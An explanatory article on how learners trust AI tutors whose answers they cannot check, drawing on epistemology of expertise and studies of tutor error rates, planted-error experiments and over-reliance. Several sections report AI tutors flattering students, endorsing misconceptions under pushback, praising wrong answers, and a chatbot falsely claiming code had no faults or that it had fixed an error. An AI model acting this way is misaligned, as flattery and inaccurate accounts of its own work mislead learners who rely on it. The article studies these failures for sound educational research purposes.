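# What learners absorb from AI tutors they cannot check

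## Relying on a tutor you cannot check

An AI tutor is a chatbot or other AI system that explains a subject, answers questions or gives feedback to people who are learning. Most AI tutors now run on a large language model (LLM), which generates text by predicting likely continuations. The text is fluent and usually correct, but some of it is false, and the wording doesn't show which parts. Researchers call such false content hallucination.

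To check an AI tutor's answer about a new subject, a learner needs some of the knowledge that the answer should supply. A student who has just asked what a standard deviation is cannot tell from the tutor's definition whether it is correct. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), finds this problem in Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a person can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

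### Epistemic dependence

Philosophers call this position epistemic dependence. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, notes that he believes many things for which he has no evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct. He cannot even read the mathematics behind relativity. He relies instead on a different kind of reason, in which person B has good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe some proposition p. B's reasons support the claim that A has done the necessary inquiry and knows what he is talking about. They do not count towards the truth of p, since the case for p is no stronger after B hears about A than it was before.

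B has not done the inquiry and cannot judge its results. He may lack the talent ever to do it, and he may not understand the results. Hardwig thinks deferring is rational even then, because a person who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. But he says it is rational only if the chain of people relying on other people ends with someone who has the evidence, and only if B has some way of finding out who the experts are.

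Both conditions are doubtful for a chatbot. An LLM has not investigated anything in Hardwig's sense. Its answers derive from a huge body of text, only some of it written by people who had the evidence. A given answer may well have originated with an expert, but the learner cannot trace it back to that person.

Hardwig described this sort of trust as blind, and Goldman asks whether a novice can do better. He considers a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other and has no opinions in the field that he trusts enough to use. A general policy of believing what people say doesn't help, because he cannot believe both. But facts about the speakers can help. Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with closed eyes while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You would be entitled to believe the descriptions until you opened your eyes and saw that the speaker was blindfolded,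 and you could draw that conclusion without knowing anything about cars.

People seem to look for such facts routinely. *Epistemic vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that humans have cognitive mechanisms that guard against misinformation, whether accidental or deliberate. *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (Sperber, 2013) goes further and attributes much of speakers' honesty to the vigilance of their audience. If that is right, developers also lose one of the signals that could lead them to fix a tutor when learners can't catch its errors. Novices rarely report even the errors that researchers plant in a tutor's answers to see whether anyone notices.

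### What a chatbot's user has to go on

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records. A chatbot's user has some version of each, but most of these versions are poor.

A learner can always ask an AI tutor for reasons, but many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only someone inside the field can tell whether they are true. A learner can follow the arithmetic in a worked solution without knowing whether it uses the right formula. Goldman allows that a listener who can't judge any single point may still reasonably infer that one expert knows more than another, if the first rebuts every point and the second never manages a rebuttal. A lone chatbot has no opponent, so the learner lacks this evidence and is left with how quickly and smoothly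 the chatbot answers. Goldman considers these signs unreliable even in people, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses show them too, and an LLM produces smooth text whether the content is right or wrong.

Agreement looks more promising: ask a second chatbot. How much this is worth depends on whether the second opinion is independent of the first, and Goldman shows why with Bayes' rule. Let H be a claim and let X and Y be two people who believe it. Learning that X believes H should multiply a novice's odds on H by the ratio

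P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false).

Learning that Y believes it as well multiplies the odds by a further ratio:

P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false).

Suppose X believes 90% of the true claims in a field and 30% of the false ones. X's belief in a claim then triples the odds that it is true. If Y is equally good and fully independent, Y's belief triples them again, to nine times the starting odds. If Y copies X, Y will believe the claim whether or not it is true, so the odds stay at three times where they started. The same holds for an imperfect copy, as long as Y is as likely to share X's false beliefs as X's true ones.

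Coady's *When experts disagree* accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea, but denies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions holds in general and argues that the formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. Whoever is right about human experts, there is reason to suspect that chatbots are not independent, because different companies train their models on much of the same public text. A learner cannot know how far two chatbots share their mistakes. Disagreement between them is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, so a textbook makes a better second opinion.

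An LLM's credentials are its exam scores. In *GenAI and the Mirage of Personalised Learning for All*, Alimardani and Jane (2025) cite OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 outscored 90% of human test takers on the United States bar exam, a claim that some later studies questioned. When Alimardani and Jane used a version of GPT-4 as a tutor in a criminal law course, they found errors in more than a third of its conversations with students. A person who passes a bar exam can normally tell a student whether an answer about theft is complete, but in this course the model's reported exam score was not a reliable guide to how well it could tutor.

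A chatbot can also gain credibility from its sources. At Dartmouth's medical school, Thomas Thesen and Soo Hwan Park followed 190 students who used an AI teaching assistant named NeuroBot TA. According to Dartmouth's *AI Can Deliver Personalized Learning at Scale, Study Shows* (2025), students may put more trust in a system that draws only on curated expert sources. Curation is a sensible reason for trust, but good sources don't guarantee accurate answers.

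Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Anyone can understand these figures without knowing oncology. The commercial interests of AI companies are just as easy to see, but knowing them does little to help a learner judge whether an answer on photosynthesis is right. A less visible bias comes from training. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) points to evidence that LLMs tend to favour approval over correctness, possibly because developers train them on human preferences and humans prefer agreeable replies. A tutor with this bias will tell a struggling student that the work is good.

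Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. Anybody may later be able to judge a claim that only experts can judge today. Hardly anyone can work out now whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. If a forecaster keeps being right, or a mechanic's repairs keep working, a layperson can conclude that they have expertise. A learner can similarly test a chatbot by asking it about a subject they already know, or by waiting to see whether what it taught them is marked correct in an exam. But a good record in one subject may not carry over to another, the same question can produce a different answer next time, and the company may replace the model.

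A track record also reflects only the errors that people notice, so an unnoticed error does not lower trust in the source. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 participants plan a course schedule with a simulated human advisor, sometimes with an AI assistant checking the advisor's work. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule, but those who saw the advisor make a mistake trusted the advisor less, and those who saw the AI correct it did not trust the AI more. The study covered a single short interaction and participants were mainly judging a human, but it suggests that one visible mistake can lower trust in a source more than a visible success raises it.

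A lone learner with these five cues is not well equipped, and Tanchuk and Taylor (2025), in *Personalized Learning with AI Tutors*, an article in the journal *Educational Theory*, argue that responsibility for trust should be a shared one, with a duty to improve the environment in which people learn. They propose five criteria for judging individuals, tools and institutions alike:

- epistemic motivation
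- epistemic inclusivity
- epistemic accountability
- epistemic accuracy
- reciprocal epistemic transparency

Accuracy is only one of the five, and it is the property a novice is least able to inspect. Pupils mostly cannot test a tutor's accuracy themselves, but a school can do so before they use it, which is a fair argument for sharing the work.

### Two ways to misjudge an answer

Epistemic trust is the willingness to accept what a source says as knowledge without checking it. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the source's reliability on the question at hand. A learner whose trust is badly calibrated can accept a wrong answer (false acceptance) or reject a right one (false rejection).

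Suppose a beginner in astronomy asks a chatbot ten questions. Eight answers are right, and the two wrong ones are both calculations of how long a planet takes to orbit its star. She accepts every answer except the correct statement that the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, which she rejects because January is cold where she lives. She has made two false acceptances and one false rejection, one more error than if she had believed everything. Calibrated trust would have meant accepting the descriptive answers and suspending judgment on the calculations. Knowing only that the chatbot is right 80% of the time would not have been enough, since that figure is the same for all ten questions.

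The beginner's mistake about January is realistic. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg showed 1,502 American adults health advice attributed to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Readers found the advice more credible when they thought it came from the human. Whether it matched common sense mattered about as much, and sometimes more, even though the counterintuitive advice was accurate. Participants were rating other people's conversations, and the study did not test learning, but the results suggest that people who cannot check an answer judge it by whether it already sounds right to them. A learner with false beliefs about a subject who does this is likely to accept wrong answers that fit those beliefs and reject correct ones that don't.

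### Facts, forms of language and stereotypes

A wrong fact is the simplest thing to absorb from a tutor and the simplest to check, since looking it up once in a textbook is usually enough. But checking every answer this way is impractical, because a learner who did so would hardly need the tutor.

A learner also picks up words, constructions and register (the variety of a language that suits a situation). The standard for these is how a community uses them, and checking means asking its members or searching a large collection of their texts. The German feedback that Herklotz and colleagues studied contained "Datenset" where a German statistician would write "Datensatz". It also used "dealen", a verb mostly associated with selling drugs, to mean "to deal with". Native speakers will stumble over these words, but someone learning German along with statistics might well repeat them.

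Stereotypes are even harder to detect, because a single answer may contain nothing wrong. Suppose a hundred learners each ask a chatbot for a short story about an engineer, and the engineer is a man in 95 of the stories. None of the stories is false or even odd, so scrutinising individual claims is of little use. The slant appears only across the whole set, and each learner has seen just one story. To find it, somebody has to collect many outputs and compare them, ideally changing one detail of the request at a time.

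### Two tutors that had the answers

Two studies report how often LLM tutors made mistakes in university courses. In both, the instructors had given the LLM correct answers in advance.

Herklotz and colleagues ran a mock exam in introductory statistics at LMU Munich in January 2024. Seventy students worked through up to 38 exercises on a platform that sent each answer to GPT-4 for feedback, along with the instructor's solution and the scoring guidelines. One researcher read all 2,389 pieces of feedback, and another checked the ones with suspected errors. They counted as an error anything that might mislead or confuse a first-semester student, and found at least one in 167 pieces, or 6.99%.

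Each student received about 34 pieces of feedback, so an error rate of seven in a hundred meant two or three faulty pieces per student on average. Of the 167 faulty pieces, 137 concerned answers that the student had got wrong, where an explanation was needed. Feedback on wrong answers contained an error 11% of the time, compared with 2.6% for feedback on right answers.

The researchers divide the errors by their probable effect. Some are easy to identify and mainly frustrate or distract. In ten cases a student wrote that spending rises by 0.3021 euros for each extra euro of income, and the feedback marked this wrong and gave the answer as 30 cents. In a question about cats and dogs, the feedback mentioned birds and fish. Even with these errors, a student who was unsure of the 0.3021 might conclude that they had misunderstood something. Other errors are hard to identify because they are well-phrased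 explanations of a concept that happen to be wrong or misleading, and students who need the explanation don't know enough to spot the mistake. For instance, eight pieces of feedback confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order, with nominal variables, whose categories do not.

The researchers made this division using their own judgement and did not test which errors students noticed. In their survey, 93% of respondents who had used the platform rated its feedback as rather or very useful. Students could be this satisfied with feedback that contained a fair number of errors, so the rating is little evidence of whether they noticed them.

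The second tutor, SmartTest, is a chatbot that asks questions and gives Socratic hints. Alimardani and Jane built it and tried it in a criminal law course at the University of Wollongong in Australia in late 2023. The questions and model answers were in a system prompt, a set of instructions to the model that students could not see. Over five test cycles, the researchers counted the conversations with at least one error, such as false information, confusing feedback or failure to correct a wrong or partial answer.

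| Cycle | Type of question | Conversations | With at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short problem scenario | 39 | 17 (43.6%) |
| 2 | Problem scenario | 43 | 23 (53.5%) |
| 3 | Problem scenario | 38 | 15 (39.5%) |
| 4 | Several short-answer questions | 26 | 7 (26.9%) |
| 5 | Several short-answer questions | 32 | 2 (6.3%) |

The model was the same throughout, so the fall in the last two cycles has other causes. The researchers improved their prompts as they went and made the task easier. By the fifth cycle, SmartTest led the conversation and the right answers were only a few words long, so the tutor was most reliable when it had the least to explain.

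Many of the errors were misplaced praise. One student, pleased with the previous compliments, typed "yay" instead of answering a question about sentence reductions, and SmartTest treated this as absolutely correct. Both errors in the fifth cycle arose from a question whose answer was "specific deterrence" and "rehabilitation". SmartTest corrected students who offered "deterrence" first but congratulated two who offered "rehabilitation" first and "deterrence" second. Alimardani and Jane, who wrote the answer key, had tried many possible replies beforehand without thinking of that order, so a student had little chance of spotting the error.

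Of 33 students who ranked their options, 17 put feedback from a human tutor first, even with a delay of a day or more, and nine put SmartTest first. Yet 76% preferred SmartTest to having no chance to practise, according to the University of Wollongong's *Researchers created a chatbot to help teach a university law class*. For many students, the realistic alternative to an imperfect tutor is no tutor. Herklotz and colleagues make the same point about large lecture courses.

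Across all five cycles, 36% of SmartTest's conversations contained an error, against 7% of the feedback in Munich. Both tutors ran on the same version of GPT-4, released in June 2023, so the model does not explain the gap. Much of it may arise because the researchers counted whole conversations for SmartTest and single pieces of feedback in Munich. If every message had an independent 7% chance of containing an error, a conversation with six messages from the tutor would have a 35% chance of containing at least one. A student can therefore have a considerable chance of meeting an error in an evening's study even when the error rate per answer is low.

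### Newer models

SmartTest used a model from June 2023, which is now very old. Alimardani and Jane took five conversations in which SmartTest had done badly and had six later OpenAI models generate the final reply three times each, scoring every attempt out of five. GPT-4o from November 2024 and GPT-4.5 from February 2025 did best, averaging about two points more than the original model. One of the six, o1-mini, did worse than the original, and another, o3-mini, varied by 3.5 points between attempts at the same reply. The researchers conclude that newer models do not necessarily do better in every respect. That is true, but five of the six did better on average, and newer models have since overtaken all six. The five conversations were also hand-picked, so they cannot be used to estimate an error rate.

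The model is also only one part of a tutor. *TEAS* (2026), which proposes a standard of trustworthiness for educational AI, reports that a small model that drew on a body of subject knowledge scored higher on the paper's own criteria than much larger leading models that did not. This compares ways of building a tutor, so it does not measure how far errors have fallen between generations of models. The Munich and Wollongong tutors also had access to the correct answers, and they still made errors.

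A reader's comment on the newsletter of Eedi, a maths-learning company, reports second-hand that the hallucination rate in its school trial with Google was 0.14%, one-fiftieth of the Munich rate. The two rates are not strictly comparable, since Herklotz and colleagues counted anything misleading. Human supervisors in the Eedi trial also still changed about a quarter of the responses, particularly on the emotional and personal side of teaching. But if tutors reach one false answer in 700, learners will have hardly any reason to doubt a particular answer, and hardly any practice at doubting when a false one comes.

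## A statistics chatbot with planted errors

The researchers in Munich and Wollongong found their tutors' mistakes by reading the transcripts afterwards. That gives an error rate but doesn't show how many of the mistakes the students noticed. Researchers who write the errors themselves know where each one is and can see what learners do about it. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a chatbot that taught introductory statistics.

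### The set-up and the main result

The chatbot was part of an online learning environment similar to Coursera's. The researchers programmed it to make a specific factual error about the topic a learner was studying. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and consulted the chatbot as much as they liked. They could also use an online textbook and search engines. Every reply had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers offered a small bonus for reports.

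These conditions should have made errors easier to catch than in ordinary homework, since the button alone hinted that some replies might be wrong. Even so, learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a Stevens News release from lead author Tiffany Li's university. Learners who met errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% on the same problems for a control group that met none.

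Learners could use the chatbot while they solved these problems, so the scores reflect how much its wrong answers affected their work, not what they would still believe a week later. Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors harmed self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can succeed at a task. Learners who follow a wrong explanation and then get the problem wrong may well blame themselves.

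### What the comparison can establish

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups differ in other respects only by luck. Li and colleagues describe their setting as quasi-experimental, meaning something besides chance helped decide who got the treatment. For instance, learners chose when to consult the chatbot. A learner who already understood a topic could skip the chatbot and never see its error, and was also more likely to get the problem right.

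Some invented figures show how misleading this can be. Suppose 100 learners know a topic fairly well and would get 80% of the problems right, while another 100 know little and would get 40% right. Twenty of the stronger learners and 80 of the weaker ones ask the chatbot and see an error, but it doesn't change how any of them score. The learners who saw the error will average 48% and the others 72%, and the whole 24-point gap is due to more of the weaker learners asking the chatbot.

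The remedy is to compare learners who are alike. If K stands for prior knowledge, the effect of an error is

Σₖ P(K = k) × [P(correct | error, K = k) − P(correct | no error, K = k)].

In the invented example, the difference in brackets is zero for strong and weak learners alike, so the formula correctly gives an effect of zero. Researchers have to decide what K should include, and they do so by reasoning about what causes what. That is the causal part of Bayesian causal inference. For the Bayesian part, they start with a judgement of how plausible each size of effect is, and then revise it in the light of the data:

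P(effect | data) ∝ P(data | effect) × P(effect).

This produces a range of possible effects with a probability for each, instead of only classifying the result as significant or not. That is useful with 177 participants, especially for questions about subgroups, because the range is suitably wide when a subgroup is small.

The method cannot make up for missing randomisation. If the learners who encountered errors were also more tired or less interested, and nobody measured this, the estimate will still be biased by those differences. More data would make it more precise but would not remove the bias.

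However, the observed gap was at least 30 points. In the invented example, self-selection alone could produce a gap that large only if the share of strong learners differed by 75 percentage points between the groups, which would be hard to miss. It is fairly safe to conclude that the errors caused much of the gap, though exactly how much is less certain.

### Unreported errors and believed errors

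A learner who doesn't report an error may not have believed it. They may have noticed it but not bothered to report it for a small bonus, had a doubt too vague to report, or ignored the chatbot's reply and used the textbook.

The accuracy figures give a rough idea of how often this happened. If they cover the same encounters as the reporting figure, learners solved the problem in 25 to 30 of every 100 encounters with an error and reported the error in about 15. So even if everyone who reported an error also solved the problem, in 10 to 15 of every 100 encounters learners solved the problem without reporting the error, though some of those solutions will have been lucky guesses.

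Many of the wrong answers would have been wrong even without the chatbot's errors, since the control group missed 34 to 40 problems in 100. The errors reduced correct answers by about 30 to 40 in 100, far fewer than the 85 in 100 errors that went unreported. The share of unreported errors therefore doesn't show how many learners believed the chatbot. But the scores are too low for most learners who didn't report an error to have recognized it.

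### How learners decided what to check

Li and colleagues also analysed surveys and interviews to find out how participants evaluated the chatbot's replies. An example helps to show why the participants' strategies failed. Suppose a survey of students gives a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 174 cm for their average height. The interval is a range of plausible values for the average. Now suppose a chatbot says it means that 95% of the students are between 170 and 174 cm tall. Beginners often believe this too, but it is false, because individual heights vary much more than that.

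Some participants checked a reply only when it conflicted with what they already knew. If they saw no conflict, Stevens News quotes Li as explaining, "they felt there was no need to check". This is an efficient rule for an expert, because a wrong statement in one's own field usually clashes with something. A beginner with no beliefs about confidence intervals will find nothing to clash with and will accept the mistake. A beginner who already misreads intervals in this way will be pleased to have it confirmed, and would have been suspicious of the correct explanation. The rule helps only if

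P(conflict | the answer is wrong) > P(conflict | the answer is right).

Both probabilities are close to zero for a complete novice, and the inequality reverses when a learner has a misconception about the topic they need help with.

Other participants felt that the chatbot knew better, especially when they were new to a topic, and accepted its answers without checking. This is defensible as a general policy because a beginner's guess is usually worse than a chatbot's answer, and Hardwig argues for deference to experts on similar grounds. But learners who never check catch none of the chatbot's errors. Li thinks that learners defer partly because chatbots sound eloquent and confident.

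Participants who trusted the chatbot less correctly reported its errors more often. However, noticing an error may itself have lowered trust, and a learner who doubts everything will also reject many correct answers, so this result alone does not show that learners should trust chatbots less.

Every participant could still check answers in a textbook or with a search engine, but this is slow. If one answer in 20 is wrong and each takes three minutes to check, a learner spends an hour for every error found. The learner also needs some understanding to recognise a contradiction. A textbook will define the confidence interval as a range of plausible values for the population mean, and a beginner may not see that this contradicts what the chatbot told them.

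*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a later study that tests redesigned chatbots, attributes missed errors to overtrust, cognitive overload and a preference for short-term gains. *Evidence, trust, and objectivity with generative AI*, an interview study of trainee science teachers, similarly warns that pressure to finish quickly can make people check less carefully without quite meaning to.

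A learner can also ask the chatbot to check its own work. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a student who had to repair faulty code as an exercise. After several failed attempts, the chatbot claimed that the code had no faults, so the exercise had no solution. Another beginner had an error message they couldn't understand, while the chatbot claimed to have fixed the error. A programmer gets an error message regardless of what the chatbot claims, but a statistics student who misreads a confidence interval gets no similar warning.

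### When the tutor agrees with the learner

Checking only when the tutor contradicts her fails the learner in a worse way if the tutor is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with users even when they are wrong. Suppose she tells the chatbot that 95% of the students are between 170 and 174 cm tall. An accurate tutor will contradict her, so she opens the textbook and may discover her mistake. A sycophantic tutor tells her that she has basically got it, so she checks nothing.

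The learner may also feel that she now has a second opinion, but the chatbot has only copied hers, so its agreement is no evidence that she is right. Such a tutor mostly harms learners who start with a wrong idea, since those who start with the correct one lose little from it.

In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) measured how much a student's suggestion changes an LLM's answer. Five OpenAI models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test covering 57 subjects. Each model saw every question both on its own and with remarks from an imaginary student, who might ask whether a particular wrong option was the answer. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, got 68% right when the student made no suggestion. Mentioning a wrong option lowered this by up to 15 percentage points, and mentioning the right one raised it by nearly as much.

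For one question, this model gave the correct option, B, a probability of 63.7%. When the student suggested C, it gave C a probability of 98.9%. Larger models were steadier, and in about 6% of cases GPT-4.1 switched to an option the student had mentioned. All five models are now old, and Arvin made them answer with a single letter, which left them no room to reason or explain.

A test by Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, is closer to real tutoring. An imaginary student states a misconception, the tutor replies, and the student pushes back. The researchers scored only the tutor's second reply. They wrote up 360 misconceptions in six subjects with the help of LLMs, and report results for 252 of them. The tutors were GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they gave way in 14.1% of 4,529 replies, or about one in seven. The rate depended on how the student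 pushed back:

| How the student pushes back | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions an advanced context in which the claim might be true | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Says that their notes support the claim | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Pleads not to be told that they are wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

These figures suggest that the tutor would back down about one time in six if the learner in the height example answered its correction by saying that her notes supported her.

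Suppose half of a learner's beliefs about a topic are false, and the tutor confirms all the true ones and, under pressure, 14% of the false ones. About one in eight of its confirmations will then be wrong. The tutor's agreement is still some evidence that a belief is true, but a learner who treats it as proof will keep a fair number of misconceptions.

The 14% figure is uncertain. Two LLMs did the initial scoring, and one of them, GPT-5.2, found no sycophantic replies among its own. Kasneci and Kasneci settled the judges' 530 disagreements by hand and classed 520 of those replies as sycophantic. They also checked 98 replies on which the judges had agreed and changed ten from acceptable to sycophantic. If that sample is representative, the true rate is above 20%.

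Some of these replies could be defended as good teaching, since a tutor may have reason to respect a course's own conventions, and blunt correction can put a struggling student off. Kasneci and Kasneci agree that tutors should be tactful, and count a reply as sycophantic only if it endorses the misconception or substantially blurs the correction. This definition is sensible, though the same two authors also decided which replies met it. No real learners took part, so the study cannot show that anyone came away with a false belief.

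A tutor can also confirm a student's mistake without being pressured to. *EduWild* (2026), which classifies the failures of teacher-configured chatbots, calls this a missed error and gives the example of a student who is praised for writing 7 × 8 = 54. A child still learning the multiplication table has no reason to check the answer.

### Who was hit hardest

In the statistics study, non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. Women and people with less prior knowledge of statistics had larger drops in accuracy when they encountered errors. Because these were different groups, counting reports is a poor way to find out whom the errors harm most.

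The release does not explain the lower reporting, but some reasons are plausible. A non-native speaker who finds an explanation odd may blame their own English, and someone new to chatbots may not know that a chatbot can be fluent and wrong. Either could still doubt the answer and solve the problem another way.

The larger drop among people with little prior knowledge is to be expected, because they can't solve the problem alone and their score depends heavily on what the chatbot tells them. Learners who know the topic can also use their own knowledge. Part of the larger loss among less knowledgeable people reflects how much they gain from an accurate chatbot.

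The larger drop among women has no equally obvious explanation. Subgroups of 177 people are small, and the women in this sample may have differed from the men in other ways, such as the courses they had taken. Someone should replicate the result before anyone designs support around it.

Li suggests keeping chatbots for later in a course, when students know the basics and are preparing for a test. Conflicts would then be more informative, and students would have something to fall back on. But this would also withhold the tutor when students most want an explanation, and a school can't stop them from opening ChatGPT at home. The doctoral dissertation *Towards the effective and responsible use of imperfect NLP-generated learning content* (Li, 2025) recommends that institutions assess the impact of AI-generated learning material before deploying it.

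### A chatbot as a crutch

A chatbot can also harm learning by doing the student's work. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025), reports a randomised experiment at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes attended four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without any help. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

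The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three groups. The first practised with only their books and notes, the second also had GPT Base, a plain chat interface to GPT-4, and the third had GPT Tutor, which was given the correct solutions and told to offer hints without revealing the answer. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. On the exam, the GPT Tutor students scored about the same as those who had practised with books and notes. The GPT Base students scored 17% lower, but did not think they had learned less. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of such experiments, puts the loss from GPT Base at 0.19 standard deviations.

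Bastani and colleagues argue that students used GPT Base as a crutch. Its users most often just asked for the answer. Later evidence also points to over-reliance. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Cosyn and Kurd-Misto, 2026) analysed 3.2 million learning interactions on the ALEKS platform. The time college students spent on word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, fell by 26.9% in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release.

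Having learners correct their own mistakes seems to help. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026), an LLM questioned adults after each mistake to guide them towards the right answer. They resolved 64% of their errors this way, and later outscored adults who had read explanations by 0.24 standard deviations on questions like the ones they had practised.

However, GPT Base was also wrong about half the time. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right in 51% of cases. Its reasoning was wrong in 42%, and it made an arithmetic error in 8%. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, suggested that these errors may have contributed to the lower exam scores.

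Bastani and colleagues test this by checking whether students did worse on problems that GPT Base tended to get wrong. On the practice problems, they clearly did. On a scale from 0 to 1, access to GPT Base raised a student's score by 0.36 on a practice problem that it always got right, and lowered it by about 0.09 on one where its reasoning was always wrong. On the matching exam problems the effects were −0.035 and −0.064, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT Base's arithmetic errors also hurt practice scores about as much as its faulty reasoning did, although high-school students should be able to catch such errors. The researchers conclude that students were mostly copying answers without following the reasoning, and that using GPT Base as a crutch was the main cause of the harm.

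Copying is a good explanation of the practice scores, but the exam data leave room for the errors to have mattered too. The standard error on the effect of faulty reasoning is 0.040, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.11 to a small gain, while the average exam loss was only 0.054. Putting GPT Base's average error rates into the paper's estimates gives

−0.035 − (0.42 × 0.029) − (0.08 × 0.099) ≈ −0.055,

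which is almost exactly the observed loss. The last two terms, which come from the chatbot's mistakes, make up a little over a third of it. All three estimates are imprecise, so the true share could be zero or well over a half. Comparing GPT Base with GPT Tutor doesn't settle the matter, because GPT Tutor both had the right solutions and withheld them from students.

The Turkish results are also relevant to the statistics study. A chatbot's errors can greatly lower practice scores with little detectable effect on a later exam, because a student who copies an answer without reading it doesn't learn the mistake either. Some participants who scored 25 to 30% with the statistics chatbot may also have been copying without reading.

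## A maths tutor whose feedback was half or wholly wrong

A student who reads a wrong explanation rather than just copying the answer may believe it, or may catch the mistake and learn by working out what went wrong. *When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) found that learners whose feedback always contained errors improved more than learners who got no feedback.

### The trial

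The 252 participants used an open-source tutoring platform to work on twelve maths problems covering three learning objectives. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups got LLM-generated feedback, with errors in none, half or all of the instances, and the fourth got no feedback. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their plans in advance, which makes it harder to go looking for a striking result afterwards.

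Learning gain was the average post-test score minus the average pre-test score. Each lesson had two test questions, which learners answered both before and after practising. The table shows the results from the published abstract, with time and confusion relative to the group without feedback.

| Feedback | Learning gain | Time on task | Confusion | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No significant gain reported | – | – | – |
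| Always right | Significant, and higher than with no feedback | No significant difference reported | No significant difference reported | Highest |
| Half wrong | No significant gain reported | No significant difference reported | No significant difference reported | Lower |
| Always wrong | Significant, and higher than with no feedback | Significantly longer | Significantly higher | Lowest |

As expected, accurate feedback helped. *Scaling, Demonstrating and Personalizing* (Worden and Heffernan, 2026) describes much larger trials on ASSISTments, a maths platform for schools, with tens of thousands of pupils aged roughly 11 to 14. Educators helped write the prompts, and an LLM and some human reviewers screened the output. In one trial, pupils who got AI-generated feedback were 16% more likely to correct their current answer and 7% more likely to succeed on the next problem.

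Oddly, feedback that always contained an error also beat no feedback, while feedback that was right half the time did not beat it significantly. If errors only reduced the benefit of feedback, the half-wrong group should have fallen between the other two feedback groups.

The abstract also contradicts itself about how useful learners found the feedback. It first reports that the always-wrong group rated its feedback as more useful than the other two groups rated theirs, but later that perceived usefulness declined as hallucinations increased. The later statement fits better with the accuracy ratings, and the researchers rely on it when they argue that subjective impressions are a poor substitute for measuring learning. These are weak grounds for preferring it, so it's best to draw no conclusion from the usefulness ratings.

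### Did noticing the errors help?

Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners in the always-wrong group noticed the inaccuracies and spent more time on the feedback, which may have led them to think about it more deeply. The group's low accuracy ratings, longer times and confusion fit this account. Confusion need not be a bad sign, and one study of deliberately incorrect examples is titled *More confusion and frustration, better learning*.

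However, the extra time may have a more mundane explanation. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) describes an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers. The platform in that experiment marked every practice answer right or wrong, even for learners who got no hints. If the later trial worked the same way, the platform would reject the wrong answers of learners who followed faulty feedback, and they would have to try again. That takes time and is confusing, whether or not the learners think any harder.

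Such marking would also have let learners find out that the feedback was wrong, even if they didn't understand why. Someone who asks a chatbot about maths at home usually has nothing like it.

The results for prior knowledge are a further problem for the researchers' account. Learners with higher pre-test scores were better at recognising erroneous feedback as inaccurate. If noticing errors produces learning, these learners should also have gained more from the faulty feedback. But the effects of feedback on learning gain, time, confusion and usefulness did not detectably depend on prior knowledge.

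This doesn't refute the account. Learners who start with high scores have less room to improve, which could hide an advantage, and 252 people split between four groups are too few to reliably detect a moderate difference between stronger and weaker learners. Worden and Heffernan, with far larger samples, found that explanations and feedback helped less knowledgeable pupils more. A better test would record which errors each learner noticed and check whether they later did better on those points.

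### Other explanations

Anyone who sees the same question twice may do better the second time. Pardos and Bhandari also repeated their test questions. They had 274 paid online workers answer three questions, practise on five problems and answer the same three questions again. Without hints, scores rose by an average of 1.85 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. With hints from ChatGPT they rose by 17 points. (The researchers had removed the hints that were wrong, which was about a third of them.)

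So repetition did little on average, but elementary algebra was a large exception. The group without hints gained almost 23 points there, presumably because these adults, who had finished high school, were remembering what they had once learned. On the other three topics, scores without hints fell slightly.

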